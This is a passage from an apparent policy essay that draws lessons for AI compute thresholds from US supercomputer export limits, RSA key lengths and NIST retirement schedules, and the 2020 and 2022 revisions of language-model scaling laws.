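| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in 73 months, which is about 4.8 doublings, or one every 15 months. But it did not change for the first 42 months. From just before the first increase to the last one, it doubled every six and a half months.

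Ordinary processors improved at a similar long-run rate. Caine (1999), in *As Computers Get Faster, Restraints Get Harder*, put a typical personal computer of 1998 at 500 MTOPS, and McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktops of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000. That 12- to 24-fold rise in six years is a doubling every 16 to 20 months, somewhat faster than the two years of Moore's law. Measured in desktop computers, the limit rose only from 14 in 1998 to between 16 and 32 in 2004. Officials raised the limit at about the right average rate, but their timing was badly wrong.

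The last increase also shows how the government chose its limits. The Federal Register notice (2002) gives the widespread availability of computers as the reason for raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, Intel's new Itanium chip reportedly prompted the change, and the new limit matched the speed of a popular 32-Itanium server that companies wanted to sell.

### Why revision was slow

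Congress added a second threshold in November 1997 because it was concerned about the spread of weapons. Under the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy then had ten days to object, and an objection turned the notice into a licence application. The President could raise this threshold only after sending Congress a report justifying the change and waiting 180 days.

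Officials could raise the civilian licence limit at once, but they had to wait to raise the notice level, and the Bureau of Export Administration tied the military limit to that level. In August 1999 the bureau declared computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS too widely available to control, but it had to keep controlling them until January 2000. The problem was worse for the later levels.

| New notice level (MTOPS) | Report to Congress | Took effect | President announced the next increase |
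|---|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | 26 July 1999 | 23 January 2000 | 1 February 2000 |
| 12,500 | 16 February 2000 | 14 August 2000 | 3 August 2000 |
| 28,000 | 30 August 2000 | 26 February 2001 | 10 January 2001 |
| 85,000 | January 2001 | 20 March 2001 | 2 January 2002 |

In July 1999 the administration promised to review its limits every six months (Federal Register, 2000). Because new limits took effect only after a six-month wait, the levels of 12,500 and 28,000 were out of date by the government's own reckoning before they took effect. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000, and the 85,000 level was then in force for nine months before the President announced its successor.

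The statute explains only part of the delay. The limit of 7,000 was already close to its planned review date when Congress passed the law, and the bureau could have raised it for civilians without waiting. The government also tended to put off reviews until the industry applied heavy pressure, as Goodman and colleagues had observed in 1995.

Some of that pressure came from Caine, an IBM vice president with an interest in looser rules. The Commerce Department had handled 390 notices in 1998 for computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. Business computers with two of Intel's new Pentium III chips were already above 2,000, and Caine warned that by late summer the department would receive 390 notices a day. Caine thought raising the level every six months would not help much, because it would mean a "fire drill every time a new chip hits the market".

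A consumer product did cross the line that summer, when Apple launched the Power Mac G4 desktop computer at the end of August 1999. The 500 MHz version had a theoretical peak of 4,000 million 32-bit operations a second. The formula counts each of these as two-thirds of an operation, which gives about 2,670 MTOPS. In a television advertisement, Apple showed the computer surrounded by tanks and told viewers that the government had classified it as a weapon. But the civilian limit had risen to 12,300 MTOPS four weeks before the launch, so a Chinese design studio could buy a G4 without a licence as long as the exporter gave notice and no department objected. Only a military buyer in Tier 3 needed a licence, and both requirements lapsed in January 2000, when the 180 days were up.

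### Clusters and the new measure of 2006

A cluster is a group of independent computers joined by software and a network to work on one problem. In 1998, a single desktop computer was about six years from reaching 7,000 MTOPS. A laboratory that could divide its problem among about 20 desktops could reach that speed immediately, with each machine far below the limit.

Some work was hard to do this way. Goodman and colleagues listed programs that process very large arrays of closely linked data, jobs that need answers almost instantly, and computers that have to fit in an aircraft or a submarine. But the list was shrinking. In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) dropped the separate limit for military buyers, which was based on the idea that an eight-processor machine was harder to obtain or assemble than a four-processor one. By then, parts for both were on sale worldwide.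 When the limit tripled three months later, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) gave the clustering of personal computers as part of the reason.

McLoughlin and Fergusson describe three reviews from 2000 and 2001 that all called for an end to MTOPS. Congress's audit office objected that the measure ignored how fast a computer fetches data from memory and how its parts connect, which often matter more than arithmetic speed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, thought no other single number would be better. In January 2001 President Clinton endorsed ending the controls altogether, but the 1997 law required them, and in 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing it.

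CTP also ranked computers in the wrong order, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the renamed export agency, explained when it replaced the measure. A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, which suits the simulations that weapons laboratories run. CTP gave vector machines little or no credit for this. It also counted operations on short numbers, which cheap chips had gained for handling sound and video, and so overstated the scientific power of ordinary computers by up to a factor of two. The Power Mac's rating came from operations of this kind. Raising the limit could not correct the ranking, because a limit high enough to exempt the clusters would also have exempted the vector machines.

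The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more and weights them by type of processor:

APP = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × N

V is the peak speed of a computer's vector processors, in trillions of operations a second, and N is the peak speed of all its other processors. The unit is the weighted teraflops (WT), and the limit for Tier 3 became 0.75 WT. A vector machine reaches that limit at 0.83 trillion operations a second, and a cluster of ordinary processors reaches it at 2.5 trillion, three times the speed. The bureau called the 0.3 weight on N a rough approximation, based on how the two kinds of machine performed across a range of applications.

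Officials had considered counting processors, or adding memory and network speeds to the formula. They rejected these ideas because the terms were hard to define or because the calculation would have needed more confidential data from manufacturers. APP was easier to calculate than CTP but still ignored the network. It added a judgement about which kind of machine mattered, which will hold only while that kind is better suited to dangerous work. Regulators have also had to raise the APP threshold several times since.

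Changing the unit meant converting every figure in the regulations, and some were very old. A limit of 500 MTOPS, in a provision on how agencies review licence applications, had stayed the same while other limits were raised several times, because officials had "repeatedly overlooked" it. Another, for countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, was 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386 chip from the 1980s. The bureau deleted the first and converted the second to 0.00001 WT.

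### The case that the controls bought time

Defenders of the controls thought they could work without being perfect. Goodman and colleagues thought that the United States gained whenever an adversary had to get its computing later, at greater cost and with less certainty than American engineers. By this standard, they judged the Cold War controls effective "beyond reasonable expectations", with few known cases in which a hostile country secretly obtained a Western supercomputer. McLoughlin and Fergusson point to the very poor state of Soviet-bloc technology when the bloc collapsed, though central planning was probably partly responsible.

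Delaying access to fast computers is most useful against a country that already has nuclear weapons. Simulating a nuclear explosion depends on data from real tests, so a fast computer alone does little for a country that has never tested a weapon. Russia and China have such data, and with enough computing power they could improve their warheads with fewer tests or conceal the work.

The rules also gave the government grounds to act after a sale. Russia reportedly evaded the licence requirement when it obtained 16 IBM computers for the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, it agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. In 1997 a Chinese military research institute had to return a Sun Microsystems computer that a Hong Kong distributor had allegedly sold without a licence.

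It is hard to establish how much time the controls gained after 1995, because the government did not try to find out. Congress's audit office found that the administration raised its limits to match what was on the market without working out which military uses each increase would enable. The administration had also never defined "widely available" or "controllable". Officials were tracking the lower bound of the Stanford test and neglecting the upper one. Their neglect is understandable, since anyone can look up which computers are on sale, while finding out what a weapons programme needs takes months of interviews. AI regulators face the same temptation, because counting the models above a threshold is much easier than finding out how much compute a dangerous capability needs.

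### AI chips in 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the sale of AI chips to China based on their performance. The rule covered a chip only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers used. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and a data rate of exactly 600. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but a data rate of 400. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the data-rate condition, which brought the A800 under control. It also added a limit on performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, to stop sellers from avoiding the rule by offering smaller chips that buyers could link together.

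## Encryption key lengths and faster factoring methods

American officials usually raised their export limits only after ordinary computers had exceeded them. Cryptographers have a similar problem with encryption keys, which must be long enough that no attacker can afford the computing needed to break them. Hardware gets cheaper and methods of attack improve, so every minimum length eventually becomes too short. Standards bodies therefore now announce years in advance when they will retire each key length.

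### Why a key length is a compute threshold

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented the RSA encryption method at MIT in 1977. To make a key, a user's software picks two large prime numbers, publishes their product, N, and keeps the primes secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key. Decrypting it requires another number, which is easy to calculate from the two primes, but nobody has published a practical way to find it without them.

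If the primes are 17 and 97, their product N is 1,649, and a person with a calculator can recover the primes in a few minutes. In RSA-2048, a common version, N is 2,048 binary digits (bits) long, or up to 617 decimal digits (Farkas, 2026, *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*). A computer can still multiply the primes almost instantly, but no known computer can recover them from a properly made N of that size.

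The key length is the number of bits in N. To set a minimum, officials estimate how many operations an attacker could perform, then require an N that would take more operations than that to factor. The minimum depends on the attacker's hardware and on the best factoring method, and both change.

### RSA-129

Martin Gardner described RSA in *Scientific American* in August 1977 and printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, later called RSA-129. O'Reilly's *The RSA Challenge* records a prize of $100 for the solution. Gardner also reported Rivest's estimate that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years (4 × 10^16) with the best method and fastest computers of the day.

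A team found the factors in April 1994, less than 17 years later, after about 600 volunteers in more than 20 countries had run the search on their computers for eight months. The team, Atkins, Graff and colleagues, titled its account *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, after the decrypted message.

They used the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance had devised in 1981. The number 1,649 shows the idea:

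1. 41² leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 1,649, and 43² leaves 200.
2. Neither remainder is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80².
3. 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder.
4. 1,649 therefore divides 114² − 80², which equals (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194.
5. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 ÷ 17 = 97.

For a large N, nearly all the work goes into finding squares whose remainders break up into small primes, because those remainders can be multiplied together to make new squares. Any number of computers can share this search. A single powerful machine then has to find the right combination, which for RSA-129 meant working through a table with 569,466 rows.

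The search took about 5,000 MIPS-years, or about 1.6 × 10^17 instructions (a MIPS-year is a million instructions a second for a year). Together, the volunteers' machines averaged 7,500 million instructions a second, about 47 times the peak speed of a Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1977. The forecast was too long by a factor of about 6 × 10^16, and faster and more plentiful hardware explains a factor of only about 50.

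Better methods explain only part of the rest, because the forecast was already far too high when Gardner printed it. In February 1978, RSA's inventors published a formula for the cost of Richard Schroeppel's faster method. At one step per microsecond, the formula gives about 19,000 years for a 129-digit number. A Cray-1 running the 1994 method would have needed about 31 years, so better methods contributed a factor of around 600, though this is a rough estimate because a step in the formula is not the same as an instruction. The remaining factor of about two trillion came from either a mistake or the assumption of a much slower method.

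The next record shows more clearly how much a new method can reduce the computing needed. In April 1996, Lenstra, Cowie and colleagues (1996) announced the factors of RSA-130, a 130-digit number. They used the number field sieve, which searches among smaller numbers than the earlier method did, so more of them split into small primes. The usual estimate of their effort is about 1,000 MIPS-years, a fifth of what the slightly smaller RSA-129 took two years earlier.

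### How Lenstra and Verheul date a key

Arjen Lenstra, who helped lead both efforts, went on to build this kind of progress into a forecast. In 2001 Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, published a model that assigns each key length a year of expiry. They took as their standard DES, an older cipher with 56-bit keys, which they considered adequate for business use in 1982. Breaking it then would have taken about 500,000 MIPS-years, so they treated that as just beyond an attacker's reach. They then assumed three rates of change:

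- the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months;
- attackers' budgets double every ten years;
- better methods halve the work of factoring a given number every 18 months.

Under the first two rates combined, the computing power an attacker can afford doubles 0.77 times a year. Adding the third rate raises the total to 1.43 doublings a year, so a key loses about 63% of its safety margin every year.

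The model also needs to know how much harder a longer key is to factor. For the number field sieve, the work grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about 8.7 × 10^15 times as much work as factoring a 512-bit one. Researchers factored a 512-bit number in August 1999, and Lenstra and Verheul rounded the work up to 10,000 MIPS-years. These figures are enough to estimate when RSA-2048 could be factored.

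| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Just out of an attacker's reach in 1999 | 500,000 × 2^(17 × 0.767) | 4.2 × 10^9 MIPS-years |
| Work to factor a 2,048-bit number with 1999 methods | 10,000 × 8.7 × 10^15 | 8.7 × 10^19 MIPS-years |
| Safety margin in 1999 | 8.7 × 10^19 ÷ 4.2 × 10^9 | 2.1 × 10^10, or 34.3 doublings |
| Years until the margin is gone | 34.3 ÷ 1.43 | 23.9 |
| Expiry | 1999 + 23.9 | late 2022 |

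If Lenstra and Verheul had allowed for hardware and budgets but not for better factoring methods, the margin would have lasted 34.3 ÷ 0.767 = 44.7 years, until 2043. Leaving out algorithmic progress would have added 21 years to the key's projected life. Giry and Bulens (2020), in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, offer an online calculator that does this calculation from a year to a key length or the reverse.

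The model's estimates have so far been cautious. It has 1,024-bit keys expiring around the end of 2001, yet the 1,024-bit RSA challenge number was still unfactored 25 years later. This is partly deliberate, because a key expires in the model once it is as weak as DES was in 1982, well before anyone is likely to break it. But the assumed rate of algorithmic progress also looks too fast. The number field sieve is still the best published method for ordinary computers, 30 years after RSA-130 was factored. Factoring methods improved in a few large jumps with long gaps between them, so a steady rate can be right on average over decades but badly wrong for any given year.

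### New records and quantum estimates

The public factoring record stood at 829 bits from February 2020 until September 2026, when AI helped break it twice. Cook (2026) reported in *New RSA number factored* that Eric Lu announced the factors of the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September. Sixteen days later, an Anthropic researcher factored the 896-bit RSA-896 using Claude and idle AI chips, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Both factorizations used the number field sieve, adapted to run on graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip used to train AI models.

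*Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks factoring records, estimates the effort to factor RSA-896 at about 30 GPU-years. By its extrapolation, a 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much computing, which a large AI company could easily supply. RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much as RSA-896, or about a trillion GPU-years.

A quantum computer could factor RSA-2048 with far less computation, because a method that Peter Shor published in 1994 avoids the search. Nobody has built a machine large enough to run this method on a real key, so researchers estimate how many qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) it would need. Qubits make frequent errors, so a machine has to combine many of them to make each reliable one.

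*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that the task would take 20 million noisy qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) cut that number at least 20-fold with the same assumptions about error rates and speed, but the run time rose from eight hours to just under a week. The newer design needs about 1,400 reliable qubits instead of 6,200, but performs two and a half times as many of the most resource-intensive operations. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for a week is 168 million. A regulator who counted only qubits would therefore see a steep drop in the requirement, even though the total qubit-hours hardly changed.

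Both estimates rest on optimistic assumptions about hardware. *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* (Ivezic, 2026) points out that Gidney assumes a grid with no defective qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe, October 2026) estimates about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days, but it uses a different type of qubit that almost never suffers one of the two main kinds of error. If that error occurred about once an hour in each qubit, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. The drop from a million to 23,000 therefore comes mostly from a change of hardware, and it depends on engineers being able to build these qubits in large numbers.

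### NIST's retirement dates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rates keys by security strength. A strength of 112 bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^112 operations. NIST puts RSA-2048 at 112 bits and RSA-3072 at 128. It retires key lengths in two stages. It first deprecates a length, which organisations may keep using if they accept the risk, and then disallows it, after which they must stop.

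These dates can slip. NIST first planned to end the use of 1,024-bit RSA keys after 2010, then let agencies keep using them, as deprecated, until the end of 2013. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), the draft of the current schedule, proposed to deprecate keys of 112-bit strength after 2030 and to disallow RSA and elliptic curves, the other main family of public-key methods, after 2035. The final version (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), published on 27 October 2026, deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030 (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*).

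| Keys | Draft, November 2024 | Final, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 (112 bits) | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| RSA-3072 and longer (128 bits or more) | Disallowed after 2035 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |

There is good reason to treat all RSA key lengths alike, because longer keys add little protection against quantum computers. Moving from RSA-2048 to RSA-3072 means an attack on an ordinary computer takes 2^16, or about 65,000, times as much computation. On a quantum computer, by Gidney's figures, it takes only about one and a half times as many reliable qubits and three times as many operations. Key length is therefore a good measure of safety only against ordinary computers. NIST's answer is to replace the methods themselves with post-quantum cryptography, which rests on mathematical problems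 that Shor's method does not solve.

The most sensitive federal systems have earlier deadlines. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), an executive order requires them to use post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. NIST expects the change to take 10 to 20 years across all deployed technology. Congress's audit office found in October 2026 that none of 24 large agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory practices it examined.

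The final schedule was under review within six weeks. On 2 December 2026 the NSA (the American codebreaking agency) and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The three offices saw no immediate and widespread threat. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI then confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses, which lie in the underlying mathematics, while testing unreleased models. Both companies brought forward the conversion of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

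The companies and agencies have not named the affected methods. Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) collects guesses from outsiders, several of which point to a widely used type of 256-bit elliptic curve. On 3 December NIST (2026) told organisations to speed up their plans, and Soghoian reports that NIST will soon publish earlier retirement dates. These findings do not affect the post-quantum standards. Anthropic had separately published a quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind some of those standards, but a panel of cryptographers judged in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical.

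Officials could not have predicted these discoveries when they planned an expiry date, but having one made the discoveries easier to respond to. Replacement standards had existed since August 2024, companies had begun to convert, and NIST could move a date that everyone was already planning around. A key length with an expiry date also lapses unless someone extends it, whereas an American export limit stayed in force, however outdated, until someone raised it. NIST (2025) also advises organisations to build systems that can switch cryptographic methods without interrupting operations, which it calls crypto agility.

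### Where key lengths and AI thresholds differ

Cryptographers can plan for a pessimistic forecast with little inconvenience to users. Moving from RSA-2048 to RSA-3072 makes decryption roughly three and a half times as much work, though it usually still takes a fraction of a second, and makes an attacker's job 65,000 times harder. Post-quantum methods are less convenient. Regenscheid (2026) lists a signature of 2,420 bytes for one of them, compared with 384 for RSA-3072, which could be a problem for satellite navigation and for messages between cars. But setting an AI threshold ten times lower as a precaution brings in more developers, each of whom may have to write risk assessments and test models that pose no unusual danger.

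Key strength also has a precise definition, and anyone can check a claimed factorization by multiplying the two primes. No similar check can show whether a model is dangerous, and nobody can say how many operations a dangerous capability requires. But NIST's ratings count the operations in the best attack known so far, so a key can be weaker than its rating for years before anyone finds out, as happened with the mathematical weaknesses disclosed in December 2026.

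Progress also affects minimum key lengths and AI thresholds differently. Cheaper hardware and better factoring methods both make keys less safe, so Lenstra and Verheul could add the two rates together, and the minimum length only ever has to rise. Heim and Koessler noted that better methods and cheaper hardware are reasons to move an AI threshold in opposite directions. A legislator who knew both rates exactly could work out when an AI threshold would need review, but would still have to decide whether to raise or lower it.

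## Scaling laws for language models and their revision in 2022

Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that, at the start of 2025, nearly every major AI regulation in force or in draft assumed that larger pretraining runs were the main source of new capabilities. AI laws that count training operations rely on a curve that researchers fitted to experiments. Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known early version in January 2020. In March 2022, a team at the AI company DeepMind showed that the compute allocation recommended on the basis of that curve was wrong, and that a model trained with a better allocation could perform much better with the same number of operations.

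### The law of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When compute was the only limit, loss followed a power law:

L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

The loss follows a power law, L = (C₀/C)^0.05, where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a fitted constant. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, at any point on the curve. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. A power law is a straight line on a graph where each step along either axis is a factor of ten, so it is easy to extend past the data.

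Loss followed similar laws for model size and for data. Doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5% if there was plenty of training text. Making a model deeper or wider while keeping the number of parameters fixed changed the loss by only a few percent.

Training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can make a model larger only by training it on less data. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each token, and concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". They advised putting most of any extra compute into size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text.

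Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion. All three were trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues had also noticed that their equations contradicted each other, because with so little extra data, their law for compute would eventually predict a lower loss than was possible under their law for data. They estimated that this would happen at about 8.6 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten, and expected their laws to fail there or earlier. They thought this point was still many orders of magnitude away, but Gopher used more than half that much compute in 2021. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations is about 12 times their estimate, so the 2020 law for compute probably never applied to models above the threshold.

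### The Chinchilla study

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split between size and data in three ways:

1. They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and noted which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50.
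2. They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, and spent each one on models of different sizes. A model that is too small cannot learn enough, and one that is too large sees too little text, so the loss is lowest somewhere in between. The best size grew as C^0.49.
3. They fitted a formula for loss to all the results. By this formula, the best size grew as C^0.46.

All three methods imply that model size and training data should grow about equally, so a developer with ten times the compute should make both about three times larger. The first two methods give about 20 training tokens per parameter at the scale of Gopher, which was trained on about one token per parameter.

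The formula for the third method is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have, because the next word of a text is not fully predictable. The second term is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the added loss from having limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

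"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its advice by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The predictions below use less rounded constants (E = 1.6934, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849), and the terms may not add up exactly.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
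| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute, 6ND | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| E | 1.693 | 1.693 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.053 | 0.085 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.221 | 0.142 |
| Predicted loss | 1.967 | 1.921 |
| Score on MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| Score on BIG-bench | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.032 relative to Gopher, but its extra training data lowers it by 0.078. The predicted loss is only about 2% lower overall, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, and 10.7 points higher on BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks. Forecasts collected in 2021 put the best MMLU score for June 2023 at 63.4%, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early.

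Some of this gain probably had other causes. Chinchilla was also trained with a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), more precisely stored parameters and a slightly different mix of text. Its training text was four times as long, so it was more likely to include some of the test material, though Hoffmann and colleagues thought this mattered less for MMLU and BIG-bench. They compared only two large models, but the gap was wide and in the predicted direction.

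### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers usually raise it at the start and then lower it until training ends. Kaplan and colleagues had planned every run for about 130 billion tokens and estimated the results of shorter runs from losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses were higher than the shorter runs would have reached if they had been planned to end there.

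Two studies from 2024 tested and rejected that explanation. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 method and then changed one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. The table gives the exponent for how fast the best model size grows with compute.

| Method | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
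| Also count the operations in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also lower the learning rate in step with each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without lowering the learning rate | 0.50 |

(The first figure corresponds to Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted to 0.73.)

The last layer turns a model's internal results into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models in the experiment and by about 90% for the smallest. The warm-up lasted 1.6 billion tokens for every model, so small models needed extra data to get past it. Small models also took too few training steps, because each step used about half a million tokens. Lowering the learning rate made little difference, and the final version matched Chinchilla's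 exponent without that change.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to a different omission. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into numbers. This table makes up half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters, but hardly matters in a very large model. Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's formula to simulate models of the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had used, and left embeddings out of the parameter counts. They got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 0.73 of the 2020 study. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

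The two explanations emphasize different details, but both trace the error to small models. A counting rule that would have had little effect for GPT-3 skewed the fitted line at the small end. The line appeared to fit very well at every point Kaplan and colleagues could check, and developers then extended it to models over a hundred times larger than any in the experiment.

### What the 2024 replication corrected

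Hoffmann and colleagues also made mistakes. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the third method. They recovered 240 data points from a chart by reading each dot's position and colour, and found that the published formula did not fit the data.

The discrepancy had two causes. The fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The paper also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. The early stop also made the results look far too precise. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on size, which is so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to establish.

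The corrected formula is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's loss is still lower, but the gap of 0.026 is little more than half what the original constants give. At Chinchilla's scale, the original formula put the optimum at about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected formula puts it at about 20, in line with the first two methods, so the practical advice was sound even though the most widely quoted equation behind it was flawed.

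Even the corrected constants are uncertain. The standard error on B, for example, is 1,293, more than half its value of 2,085. Several combinations of constants fit the same experiments almost equally well but give different predictions for much larger models.

### How much the revision matters for a threshold

Both teams found that loss falls smoothly and predictably as compute grows, provided that the developer keeps to one training recipe and scales it up sensibly. The 2022 revision changed the constants and the best use of a compute budget. It also added a floor, which the 2020 law for compute lacked, so loss levels off at a minimum value, E. Only the part of the loss above E falls as a power law, and halving it takes about 50 times as much compute.

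The change in how best to use compute matters most to a regulator. By the corrected formula, a model with 47 billion parameters trained on 890 billion tokens would have matched Gopher's loss with 2.5 × 10^23 operations, half as many as Gopher used.

The difference grows with scale. At 10^25 operations, the 2020 advice leads to a model with about 4 trillion parameters trained on 420 billion tokens, and the corrected formula gives it a loss of 1.95. A developer following the 2022 advice could reach the same loss with about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, an eighth as many. These figures extrapolate well beyond the data in both studies, so the factor of eight is only a rough guide. But a legislator who used the 2020 law to set a threshold in 2021 could easily have set it several times too high.

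The 2022 revision corrected a poor measurement of how models learn. The way they learn had not changed, so the revision was not quite drift or a break. To an official watching from outside, it would have looked like sudden drift, because developers needed much less compute to reach the same loss and no new chips or model designs explained the change.

Developers can also have good reason to depart from the Chinchilla ratio. The ratio gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but a company with millions of users also pays to run the model, and smaller models are cheaper to run. Marin Community's *About Delphi* (2026), which documents a family of openly published models, notes that a smaller model trained on more data than the ratio prescribes may be the better choice for heavy use.

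Such training makes a compute threshold err in the other direction. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, more than Chinchilla's training took, but the corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.02, which is worse than Chinchilla's. A regulator who ranked the two models by operations would therefore put them in the wrong order. A balanced model could reach a loss of 2.02 with less than a fifth of the compute.

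### Predicting loss in 2026

Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) keeps separate exponents for size and data, as in Chinchilla's formula, but links the two terms the way Kaplan's did. On one large set of published training runs, this cut the error in predicting larger models by about two-thirds and the error for larger datasets by more than half, but it hardly helped with the most distant predictions. When the researchers fitted both formulas to a much narrower selection of runs, the new formula's error on those distant predictions was about a sixth of the old one's. The choice of formula therefore matters most when there are few experiments to fit, as is usual outside large AI companies.

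The scaling laws for Marin Community's Delphi models extrapolate 300 times past the fit, according to the title of the accompanying article. The models all follow one recipe, learn mostly from English web text and have had no post-training. The fit therefore predicts what the same team would get from a larger run, but it is a much weaker guide to what a rival with different data would get. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls a scaling law a local empirical model because its slope can differ from one range of experiments to another.

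Caputo thought in early 2025 that the returns to larger pretraining runs might be running out, because several leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest models and good training text was scarce. But in a 2026 analysis, Cotra and colleagues at METR found that the losses of OpenAI's models were falling faster, though the analysis does not show whether the old formula would have predicted this.

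### From loss to particular abilities

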